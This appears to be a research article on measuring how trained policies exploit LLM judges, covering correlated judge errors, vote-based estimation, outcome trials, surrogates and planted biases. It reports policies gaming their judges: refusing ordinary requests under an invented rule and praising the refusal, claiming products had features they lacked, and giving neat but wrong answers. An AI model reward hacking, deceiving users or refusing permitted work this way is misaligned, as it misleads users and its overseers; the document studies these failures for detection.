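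The training judge's scores never diverged from the reference judge's, even though the answers had become useless. One policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule against them and added a passage praising the refusal. Liu and colleagues read 100 of its outputs and found this strategy throughout. They rewrote the instructions for the reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, to target the strategy, but the judge still scored these answers highly.

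The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a model judge compares answers, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. This result placed the policy, a small model, above several leading models. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the policy scored only 39%, but another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86%.

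GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show that a reference from another developer would have been fooled. Training the judge on the reference's reasoning also seems to have mattered. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without it, the resulting policies fooled only their training judges, and the reference score fell. Developers should therefore avoid training a judge on the outputs of the model they plan to use as a reference.

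Checking the judges on ordinary answers would not have predicted these results. A judge that used rubrics without reasoning agreed with the reference about as well as a reasoning judge did (0.897 and 0.893, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only training with the reasoning judge produced policies that fooled the reference. A person who read a few of the highest-scoring outputs would have noticed the refusals immediately.

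### How often judges err together

Several researchers have measured how far model judges share their errors. The usual measure is the correlation between two judges' mistakes, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. When *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, their combined verdicts carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The earlier example, in which one exploit in ten fools everyone, has a correlation of 0.44.

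Real judges reach similar levels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well judges from seven model families could tell whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the errors of 21 combinations of model and prompt when checking labels for online products.

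| Source | Judges | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 frontier models from different developers | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 frontier and 5 small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

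Unanimous agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some answers counted as wrong may be defensible readings. But the panel's accuracy was 72%, compared with the 94% expected of independent judges, and differences in item difficulty explained only about 7% of that gap.

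Choosing judges from different families helps less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Among frontier models, Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between developers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07. A weaker judge may therefore be worth adding to flag possible problems, although it shouldn't outvote the strong ones. A majority of the mixed group of 11 judges chose the right answer 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different developers.

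A low average correlation between judges' votes does not prove that a panel is safe either. Hossain and colleagues constructed cases in which a group of biased judges made the majority verdict wrong. As the share of such cases rose to 20%, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The panel therefore counted as more independent under the formula, even though its majority verdicts had become less reliable.

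All these measurements come from ordinary outputs, and the correlation on a trained policy's exploits could be quite different.

### Estimating error rates from the votes alone

With three or more judges, a statistical method can estimate both the exploit rate and each judge's accuracy without expert ratings. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed the method, a type of latent-class model, in 1979 for human observers. It treats whether each output is an exploit as unknown. It starts by assuming that the majority vote is right and calculates each judge's sensitivity and specificity on that basis. It then uses those figures to recalculate the probability that each output is an exploit, giving more weight to the judges that seem more accurate, and repeats both calculations until the estimates stop changing.

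Three judges are just enough to estimate the exploit rate without an answer key. Their flags can form eight patterns, and because the shares of the patterns must add up to 100%, seven of those shares are independent. This matches the number of unknowns, which are the exploit rate and the sensitivity and specificity of each judge. Two solutions fit the votes equally well, because "exploit" and "honest" can be swapped. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the solution that agrees with the majority vote, which assumes that the majority is usually right.

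The method also assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent among exploits and among honest outputs. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are exploits. All three judges miss 20 of these. Each judge independently catches 8 in 9 of the other 180, and no judge flags an honest output. The method will report an exploit rate of 18% and a sensitivity of 89% for each judge, when the true figures are 20% and 80%. The model still fits the votes perfectly, because an exploit that no judge flags gets the same votes as an honest output.

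Training can make the error much worse. Suppose the policy learns to use the shared blind spot more often, so that 400 of its outputs are now exploits and 220 of those fool every judge. The votes haven't changed, so the estimate is still 18%, although the true rate has doubled from 20% to 40%. Measures of disagreement fail for the same reason. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* notes that vote entropy, a common measure, is zero for every unanimous panel, whether the panel is right or wrong.

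Shared false alarms cause the opposite mistake. If all three judges wrongly flag an unusual but honest style, the method treats their agreement as near-certain proof of an exploit. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a three-judge example in which a method that assumes independence assigns near-certainty to the wrong answer, even though it uses the correct error rate for each judge. The paper also proves that adding judges does not necessarily help. Even if every judge is better than chance, they may sometimes all be biased toward the same wrong answer, which the method treats as overwhelming evidence.

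Balasubramanian and colleagues propose models that allow judges' errors to depend on one another, and these did better than the older methods on three sets of real judgements. Such models can discount votes that largely repeat each other, but they still can't recover the 220 hidden exploits in the example, because the votes contain no information about them. Kohli found that the Dawid–Skene method and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panels had lost through shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

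### Testing whether a judge contradicts itself

Researchers can find some errors by looking for contradictions in one judge's verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sage, a test that does this using 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers to a question twice, with the order swapped the second time. Sage counts how often the swap changes the verdict and looks for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the answers have a true ranking, at least one verdict in each contradiction must be wrong. The judge has therefore made at least as many errors as the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking.

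Contradictions were common when the answers were similar in quality. When six different models wrote the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave contradictory judgments on 7% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 14%. When one model wrote all six, as happens when a training judge compares several answers from the same policy, the rates rose to 25% and 44%. Across 13 models, Sage scores correlated at about 0.8 to 0.9 with error rates on human-labeled tests. A full run costs less than $7, so Sage is a good way to reject unsuitable judges before training.

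Sage cannot detect a consistent bias. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never contradicts itself, so a policy that learns to exploit this preference will not create contradictions. The policy may even remove some, because a judge with a strong preference for one answer is less likely to reverse its verdict when the answers are swapped. Combining three judges made verdicts 2% to 15% more consistent than the best single member's, but judges that share a bias would also give consistent verdicts. A fall in contradictions during training is therefore not evidence that exploits have become rarer.

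Another test checks whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own marks on separate criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had judges rate answers from Arena-Hard on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. The five marks left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, and about 90% in those of DeepSeek-R1-32B when it did not reason first. An unexplained verdict may still be right, so these figures are not error rates. But they mean that a developer who trains on the overall verdict can't tell from the criteria what the policy is learning to do. Converting the verdicts into a ranking hid the problem, because the ranking looked almost perfectly stable.

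### Checking the outputs that every judge accepts

Experts should rate some of the outputs that every judge accepted, because these include any exploits that all the judges missed. Suppose the reference judges flag 200 of 1,000 outputs, and experts confirm that 150 of these are exploits. The experts also examine a random 100 of the 800 outputs that no judge flagged, and find 5 exploits. At that rate, the 800 would contain about 40 exploits, which raises the estimated exploit rate from 15% to 19%. The estimate is rough, because finding 5 in a sample of 100 is consistent with anywhere from 13 to 90 exploits among the 800. Repeating the check at later checkpoints would reveal a large shift towards exploits that every judge misses, provided the experts can recognise them.

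## Waiting for real-world outcomes

An answer may convince every model judge and expert who reads it and still fail the person who acts on it. Real-world outcomes take longer to collect than expert ratings, but they can reveal exploits that every reviewer missed.

### Grading the judge's grades

Researchers have to set up this check before anyone knows the results. They save every output with the training judge's score, then write down which outcome they will measure and on what date. For the patient with a stent, the outcome might be whether the patient attended a check-up within six months. Fixing this in advance stops researchers from picking whichever outcome best matches the judge's scores. They then measure the outcome for every output, or for a random sample from each band of scores, not just for the outputs someone chose to act on.

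Even without exploits, high-scoring outputs usually do less well than their scores suggest, because some of them scored well by luck. Researchers therefore need to know what outcomes followed a given score before training. Suppose 70% of patients attended a check-up when the untrained policy's answers scored between 0.8 and 0.9. After training, the policy writes many more answers that score in this range, but only 55% of the patients attend. If the patients and questions are comparable, lower attendance at the same score is the sign of exploitation.

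The shortfall also gives an estimate of the exploit rate. Let *h* be the success rate of answers at this score before training, *e* the success rate of exploits, *s* the success rate after training and *r* the share of answers that are exploits. Then

*s* = (1 − *r*)*h* + *re*, so *r* = (*h* − *s*) / (*h* − *e*)

If patients who receive exploits attend 40% of the time, the exploit rate is 15/30, or 50%. If they never attend, it is 15/70, or 21%. Researchers rarely know *e*, but it can't be below zero, so the exploit rate must be at least 21% to explain the shortfall. The estimate counts only the exploits that training added, because the 70% already reflects the judge's ordinary errors.

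A judge's scores sometimes agree with the outcome. In *D2K-Bench* (2026), a model judge graded programs written for graphics chips without seeing how fast they ran. Models that the judge scored higher generally wrote faster programs. These were averages over 26 tasks, so they don't show whether the judge could pick the fastest program for a single task.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

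In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models, which experts had already rated. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24 of the ideas, and human experts wrote 19. Each researcher chose some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing who had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

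| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas first led by 0.79 points overall but ended 0.56 points behind. The final deficit could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell more than the other group's, and that difference was statistically significant on all four measures. Random noise in the first reviews is a poor explanation, because it would have affected both groups and largely averaged out.

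Differences in effort might explain part of the result. Researchers spent 113 hours on the average human idea and 94 on the average AI idea. However, reviewers found that the two groups' projects followed the original ideas equally closely and had equally good code.

Judging by the reviews, a better explanation is that reviewers often assumed before the experiments that a method would work, or gave credit for ambitious plans. One AI idea earned high marks for excitement partly because it proposed a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with a model judge to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced human evaluation this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas, but leaving those six out hardly changed the results.

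The first scores were also weak predictors of which ideas within each group would succeed. The correlation between the first and later overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. With only 24 AI ideas, the true correlation for that group could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3, so the first reviews may still have had modest predictive value.

The experiment shows that a clear lead in expert opinion can disappear once someone does the work. It doesn't measure an exploit rate, because people gave the first scores and nobody had trained the AI system on them. The trained policy's lead in Goel and colleagues' study could also disappear if someone carried out the research plans.

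A newer study, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), used AI systems for nearly every step. It gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing. Each model, working alone or as a team, proposed five small experiments per paper and ranked them by how worthwhile they seemed. Two other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three model auditors judged the results.

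The models' top choice was also the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing the experiment the model wrote down first worked about as well. The top choice was no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new. The auditors saw the results before judging them, but they were still model judges, and two of the three were among the models being tested.

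Kanke also deleted the original results and reran the analysis code for every experiment on a fresh machine. This catches invented numbers, but it repeats any mistake in the code. Having a second team write its own code from the description would be a stronger test.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) used later publications as the outcome. An AI model wrote 200 research ideas, half of them after retrieving papers published before June 2023. Jiang then searched papers from the next 30 months for similar work and scored each idea by the citations and venue of its best match. A model judge gave the two halves almost the same overall score (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10), but 81% of the ideas based on retrieved papers matched a later paper, compared with 42% of the others. Among the ideas based on retrieved papers, those the judge rated more novel tended to have slightly worse outcomes (a correlation of −0.29).

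This outcome has serious weaknesses. An unusual idea is less likely to resemble a published paper, so some of the negative correlation may come from the method itself. An idea that nobody pursued scores zero even if it is excellent. The model's training data ran to December 2023, so it may include some of the papers that the model's ideas supposedly anticipated.

### Advice and what people did with it

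The clearest example of good ratings that didn't last comes from simulated shopping. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small model to advise customers who couldn't see the products' features. A larger model played the customer and judged the advice. It judged one copy's advice right after deciding what to buy, and the other's only after learning more about how the purchase had turned out.

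Two hundred people then each tried one of the two copies. They rated the advice, those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the advice again. Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, with the maximum for the lowest price.

| | Trained on first impressions | Trained on outcomes |
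|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The models received nearly equal first ratings, but one model's advice left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. Training on first impressions had taught models to claim that products had features they lacked. The judge could only predict how the purchase would turn out, and the policy had learned to make that prediction too optimistic.

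Real advice rarely has such a clear outcome. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group discussed hobbies. A model judge screened the advice for harm, and people reviewed what it flagged. Only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's.

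This isn't evidence of an exploit, because the judge measured safety rather than benefit and nobody had trained GPT-4o against it. But the result shows that a transcript may reveal little about whether advice helps. Looking only at people who followed the advice can also mislead. Their well-being improved more than other people's, but so did that of people who followed advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make a change may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better afterwards.

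*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) avoids this problem by analysing everyone in its trial, however much they used the well-being app it tested. Students with the app did better than the control group on positive emotions and sense of belonging, so outcome trials of AI advice can find benefits.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 Kenyan clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations and rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes better in the AI group. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the results were consistent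 with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients in the AI group to 1 more.

A modest benefit is therefore still possible. The officers could also copy GPT-4o's suggestions into their notes, so some of the higher ratings may reflect better notes rather than better care. The trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, but that comparison included few patients.

Studies that report real-world outcomes are fairly uncommon. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review, found that only 5 of 11 studies reported patient outcomes. To measure exploitation, a trial would also have to give one group advice from the policy before training and another group advice from the policy after training, then compare the judge's scores with the two groups' outcomes.

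### Forecasts and analysis

A strategy memo or market analysis is hard to grade at first, but parts of it may be easy to grade later. Researchers can ask the policy to turn its main claims into yes-or-no questions that resolve by a set date, and to give the probability that each answer will be yes. Once the questions resolve, researchers calculate the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so a lower score is better.

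The Brier score is hard to improve by sounding confident. If an event has a true probability *p* and the policy states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

A policy's expected Brier score is best when it states the true probability. Suppose a model judge gives higher grades to bold analysis, and the policy learns to say 90% when the true probability is 60%. Its grade from the judge goes up, but its expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.33.

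The first term depends only on the question, so a policy that picks its own questions can score well by choosing easy ones. The models in Kanke's study predicted whether their own experiments would pass a threshold. GPT-6 Astra had a much better Brier score than Claude Fable 5.1 (0.120 against 0.222), largely because only 20% of its experiments passed, compared with 55% of Claude Fable 5.1's. Always predicting those rates would have scored 0.160 and 0.248, so the models improved on a constant forecast by closer amounts, 0.040 and 0.026. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, scored 0.251, which is worse than the score of about 0.206 it would have had by always predicting its own pass rate.

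The models had also chosen the thresholds. Four sets of proposals tested nearly the same hypothesis about prediction errors, and reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three had required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required 8 and failed. The policy should therefore not choose the questions or thresholds.

Instead of asking a judge for a grade, researchers can ask it how likely the work is to succeed, then calculate its Brier score. Kanke used fresh copies of the models as judges and had them make forecasts from only the original paper and the short plans. The judges were about as accurate as the models that had designed the experiments, and averaging the forecasts of all six judges gave a score of 0.179, compared with 0.192 for the designers. If a judge's Brier score gets worse as a policy trains against it, even though the questions are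 no harder, the policy may be learning to mislead the judge.

Forecasts cover only part of an analysis. A memo can correctly predict a fall in sales but give the wrong reason, and a reader who acts on that reason may make a bad decision.

### Writing

Which outcomes are useful to measure depends on what the writing is for. Researchers can check whether readers of a manual complete the task, or whether readers of a summary can answer questions about the original document. A novel or a personal essay has no comparable test.

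Publishers can easily count sales and clicks, but a headline may win clicks by promising something the article doesn't contain. If developers train on clicks, they only replace one exploitable score with another. It helps to also measure something that misleading text would increase, such as refunds, complaints or the share of readers who stop after the first paragraph. If developers start training on those measures, they will need new ones to check for exploitation.

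### Problems with selection, luck and delay

Organisations usually try only the ideas they expect to work. Suppose a laboratory funds the 50 highest-scoring of 1,000 ideas and 20 succeed. This 40% success rate doesn't show whether the judge's scores helped unless someone knows how the other ideas would have done. If they would also have succeeded 40% of the time, the scores didn't help the laboratory choose better ideas. The laboratory could get a comparison by also funding 50 of the remaining ideas, chosen at random. The teams shouldn't know the scores, since a team that believes it has a top idea may work harder on it.

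The outcome also depends on the skill of whoever carries out the idea, as *IdeaScientist* (2026) notes. In Kanke's study, the auditors rejected 18% of the experiments carried out by Claude Opus 5.5 as unsound, but only 3% of those by GPT-6.1 Sol. Assigning ideas to teams at random prevents differences in skill from systematically favouring one policy, but those differences still add noise. Giving each idea to several teams reduces the noise but costs more.

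Developers may have replaced the policy by the time the outcome arrives. The Kenyan trial enrolled patients between April and July 2025 and published its results in June 2026, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that newer models may perform differently. Even a short trial can have this problem. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) ran a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot and had to retrain one of its models. Old outcomes can still be useful if developers keep using the same judge, because the outcomes show which of its high scores were misleading.

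Automation can shorten the wait for some kinds of research. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), language models proposed ideas for improving AI training, then wrote and ran the code to test them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's best idea in one test raised accuracy from 48.0% to 60.4%. This works only where a computer can run the experiment and measure the result, so it can't shorten the wait to see whether a patient recovers.

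Some predictions never resolve. Suppose a policy makes 100 high-scoring predictions, of which 60 resolve and 45 of those are correct. Accuracy is 75% on the resolved predictions, but it could be anywhere from 45% to 85% on all 100. The unresolved predictions are unlikely to be a random sample, because vague predictions are harder to resolve. Jiang found that many of the ideas that the judge scored highly but that matched no later paper were grand and vague. A policy that learned to write this way would have few recorded failures, so researchers should also track whether the share of unresolved predictions rises during training.

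### Early signs that stand in for late outcomes

Researchers can shorten the wait by using a surrogate outcome, an early result measured in place of a later one. For example, they might record whether people book a check-up within two weeks instead of whether they are in good health a year later.

It isn't enough for the surrogate to predict the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter condition, which requires the surrogate to account for the treatment's whole effect. For AI advice, this means that among patients with the same surrogate result, the later outcome must not depend on which policy advised them:

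*P*(outcome | surrogate, policy) = *P*(outcome | surrogate)

Suppose that with the untrained policy, 40% of patients book a check-up. A year later, 70% of those who booked and 50% of those who didn't are well, or 58% overall. Developers then train the policy to increase bookings, and the share rises to 80%. If those rates stayed the same, 66% of patients would now be well (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50%). But suppose the policy has only learned to nag, and the extra patients who book don't go to their appointments. They do no better than before, so the overall figure stays at 58% even though bookings, the surrogate, have doubled.

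Liang and colleagues found that customers' first ratings were significantly correlated with the real value of their purchases for the model trained on outcomes, but found no significant correlation for the model trained on first impressions. Customer satisfaction was thus a reasonable surrogate for real value with the first model but a poor one with the second, which had learned to raise satisfaction directly.

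Developers already use surrogates in training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions from users, which were positively correlated with whether people kept using the service. Across ten past updates, a model's predictions of the reaction rate had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate, but this does not measure how well they predicted whether people stayed. The paper also warns that the reaction score, used alone, would mainly reward a positive tone.

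Training can make a surrogate stop predicting the late outcome, so a check from before training isn't enough. Researchers can keep measuring the late outcome for a random sample of users after each round of training. If the late outcome stops improving while the surrogate keeps rising, the surrogate has become another score that the policy exploits.

### How many cases a noisy outcome needs

Even when a policy's advice is better, other influences can hide the difference. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the success rates of two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

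*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Suppose half of patients attend a check-up after the untrained policy's advice, and the trained policy's advice would raise attendance to 60% if everyone took it seriously. Detecting that difference takes about 385 patients per group. But if only a third of patients take the advice seriously, attendance rises to 53.3%. The effect is a third as large, so the trial needs about nine times as many patients, or about 3,500 per group.

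A trial that is too small can make a real advantage seem to have vanished. If attendance is equal in two groups of 385, the margin of error for the difference is about 7 percentage points, which rules out a gain of 10 points but not one of 3.3. With 3,500 per group, the margin is 2.3 points, small enough to rule out both. Researchers should report the range of effects that fit the data, and call an advantage lost only if that range excludes the gain they expected from the scores.

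Studies of rare outcomes need especially large samples. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 9,000 patients to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Later simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as hospitalisation and death, would take more than 100,000 patients. Attitudes are much easier to study because every participant provides a rating. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day study of relationship advice from AI, aimed for 380 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. But it measured outcomes such as closeness to the AI and willingness to ask it for advice, not whether people's relationships improved.

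For research, the main obstacle is the time and money each case takes. Si and colleagues recorded 103 hours of work per idea. At that rate, testing 385 ideas in each of two groups would take about 79,000 hours of skilled work. Kanke's automated approach cost only about $15 to $24 for each set of five experiments, but it relied on model auditors to judge whether the results were good.

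## Testing the methods where the truth is known

Researchers can test a measurement method first on tasks that have an answer key, such as mathematics problems. They hide the key from the policy and the training judge, let the policy optimise the judge's score, and estimate the exploit rate as they would for essays or advice. Then they use the key to calculate the true rate and compare it with the estimate. The trial should include some policies that did not exploit the judge, because if they all did, a method that always reports exploits would be right about every policy.

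### A hidden answer key

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on grade-school mathematics. The model wrote four answers to each problem and judged them itself without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning when it answered the problems, which kept its accuracy low and left many opportunities for exploits. Zhou separately checked each final answer against the answer key.

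On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% before training to 93.8% afterwards, averaged over three runs. The policy's accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge overrated the policy by 51 percentage points at the start and by 74 at the end. Most of the final gap was ordinary error that existed before training, and training added about 23 points. The newly accepted mistakes were neatly laid out, fairly short answers with wrong arithmetic rather than formatting tricks.

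Zhou also derived a limit on how large this gap can get. Let *a* be the policy's accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate *p* is the correct answers it accepts plus the wrong ones it accepts:

*p* = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

*p* − *a* = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*

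The gap is largest when the judge accepts every wrong answer (*f* = 1) and rejects no correct ones (*m* = 0), so

*p* − *a* ≤ 1 − *a*

Before training, *a* was 0.209, *f* was 0.651 and *m* was 0.036. The gap was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, and the limit was 0.791. The table compares the limit with the gap after training in four settings.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Gap after training |
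|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics without reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics without reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The bound can't fail if researchers measure accuracy and the pass rate at the same time, because a judge cannot accept more than 100% of answers, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The informative result is how close the gap came to the limit when accuracy was low. The table also uses accuracy from before training, which works only if training leaves accuracy unchanged. Nagori and colleagues (November 2026) found that accuracy on medical questions was 0.21 after training, compared with 0.51 for the base model. Using the base model's accuracy would give a limit of 0.49 instead of the correct 0.79.

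Zhou's data also show how closely a comparison with other judges would have matched the truth. Suppose a panel accepted an answer only if the training judge and two judges from other model families all accepted it. The panel's pass rate would have been 21 points below the training judge's before training and 27 points below it afterwards, while the true gaps were 51 and 74 points. The panel would have shown the gap growing by 6 points when it actually grew by 23, because the other judges also accepted many of the policy's new mistakes.

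With an answer key, researchers can run a control in which the policy trains on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts. In Zhou's control runs, the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the judge's reward had caused the inflation. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the larger of two small policies gained 5.4 points when it trained on correct answers, while the smaller one gained 2.2, which could be chance. Without the control, flat accuracy for the smaller policy under a model judge could be mistaken for evidence that the judge was at fault.

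Exploitation does not appear in every run. When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Runs like those two are useful for counting a method's false alarms.

Researchers can also run a trial with fewer resources by skipping training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them itself. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true rate. When Zhou kept the program the judge rated highest out of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

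### Answers that get no score

Nagori and colleagues' judge returned no score for 28% to 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily. Researchers who drop such answers may be dropping the ones most likely to be exploits.

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, the judge fails to score 350 of them, and 130 of the other 650 are exploits. The exploit rate is 20% among the scored answers. Among all 1,000, it could be from 13%, if none of the unscored answers are exploits, to 48%, if all of them are. Checking a random sample of the unscored answers narrows this range. If experts check 50 of them and find 40 exploits, the best estimate for all 1,000 answers is 41%.

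Comparing the rate before and after training doesn't solve the problem if the share of missing scores has changed. If the judge scored nearly every answer from the untrained policy, the earlier rate covers all kinds of answers, while the later rate leaves out a third of the answers.

Some evaluations deliberately exclude items with missing scores. *GPBam* (2026), a test on German law exams, skips an essay if the program cannot find a score in the judge's response. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found a similar rule in the official scorer for ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents. That scorer penalises wrong answers but drops unanswered questions from the total, so a system with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones could raise its score from 60% to 86% by leaving 30 of the wrong ones blank. The revised scorer counts a missing answer as zero. *The Linguistic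 Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) calculates accuracy from scored answers only, but reports the number of unscored ones next to it.

Researchers measuring exploit rates should report missing scores as a separate category for each policy and checkpoint. Counting a missing answer as zero makes sense for accuracy, since the user got nothing, but it makes less sense for an exploit rate, because nobody knows whether the unscored answer would have fooled the judge.

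A policy can also stop answering. Sahoo and Shenk, in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, then tested it on 320 yes-or-no legal questions. The share of responses with an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 10.9%, and accuracy over all the questions fell from 50% to 7.2%. Among the questions it answered, accuracy rose from about 56% to 66%, so a researcher who looked only at those would have seen no harm. That rise rests on only about 35 answers and could be chance.

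Training against a model judge can have a similar effect. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), when judges share a doubt, the trained model learns to refuse, and combining several judges does not prevent this. Researchers should therefore count refusals as well as wrong answers.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

Researchers can test their methods without an answer key by planting an exploit themselves. Wang and colleagues did this in a test environment called CHERRL, where their judge adds a bonus for a chosen feature. They know which answers got the bonus, so they know when the policy started getting it. Other researchers similarly plant loopholes for coding agents.

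The team tested four features: particular words, a rigid format, blessings, and self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for each feature, once on general instructions and once on medical conversations, for a total of eight runs. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six. In the other two, it did not learn to add blessings to its answers to general instructions or to use the rigid format in medical conversations, probably because it rarely did either by chance.

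Exploitation started anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues explain much of this variation with an odds ratio, calculated from the first 60 steps. The ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it, so a ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in good answers. In the runs on general instructions, the ratio was 1.09 for the chosen words (exploitation began at step 116), 0.86 for the format (step 301) and 0.53 for self-praise (step 478). Exploitation started sooner when the ratio was higher because training on good answers also makes any feature they share more common, so the policy finds the bonus sooner. The pattern is similar in the medical runs, but six runs is a small sample.

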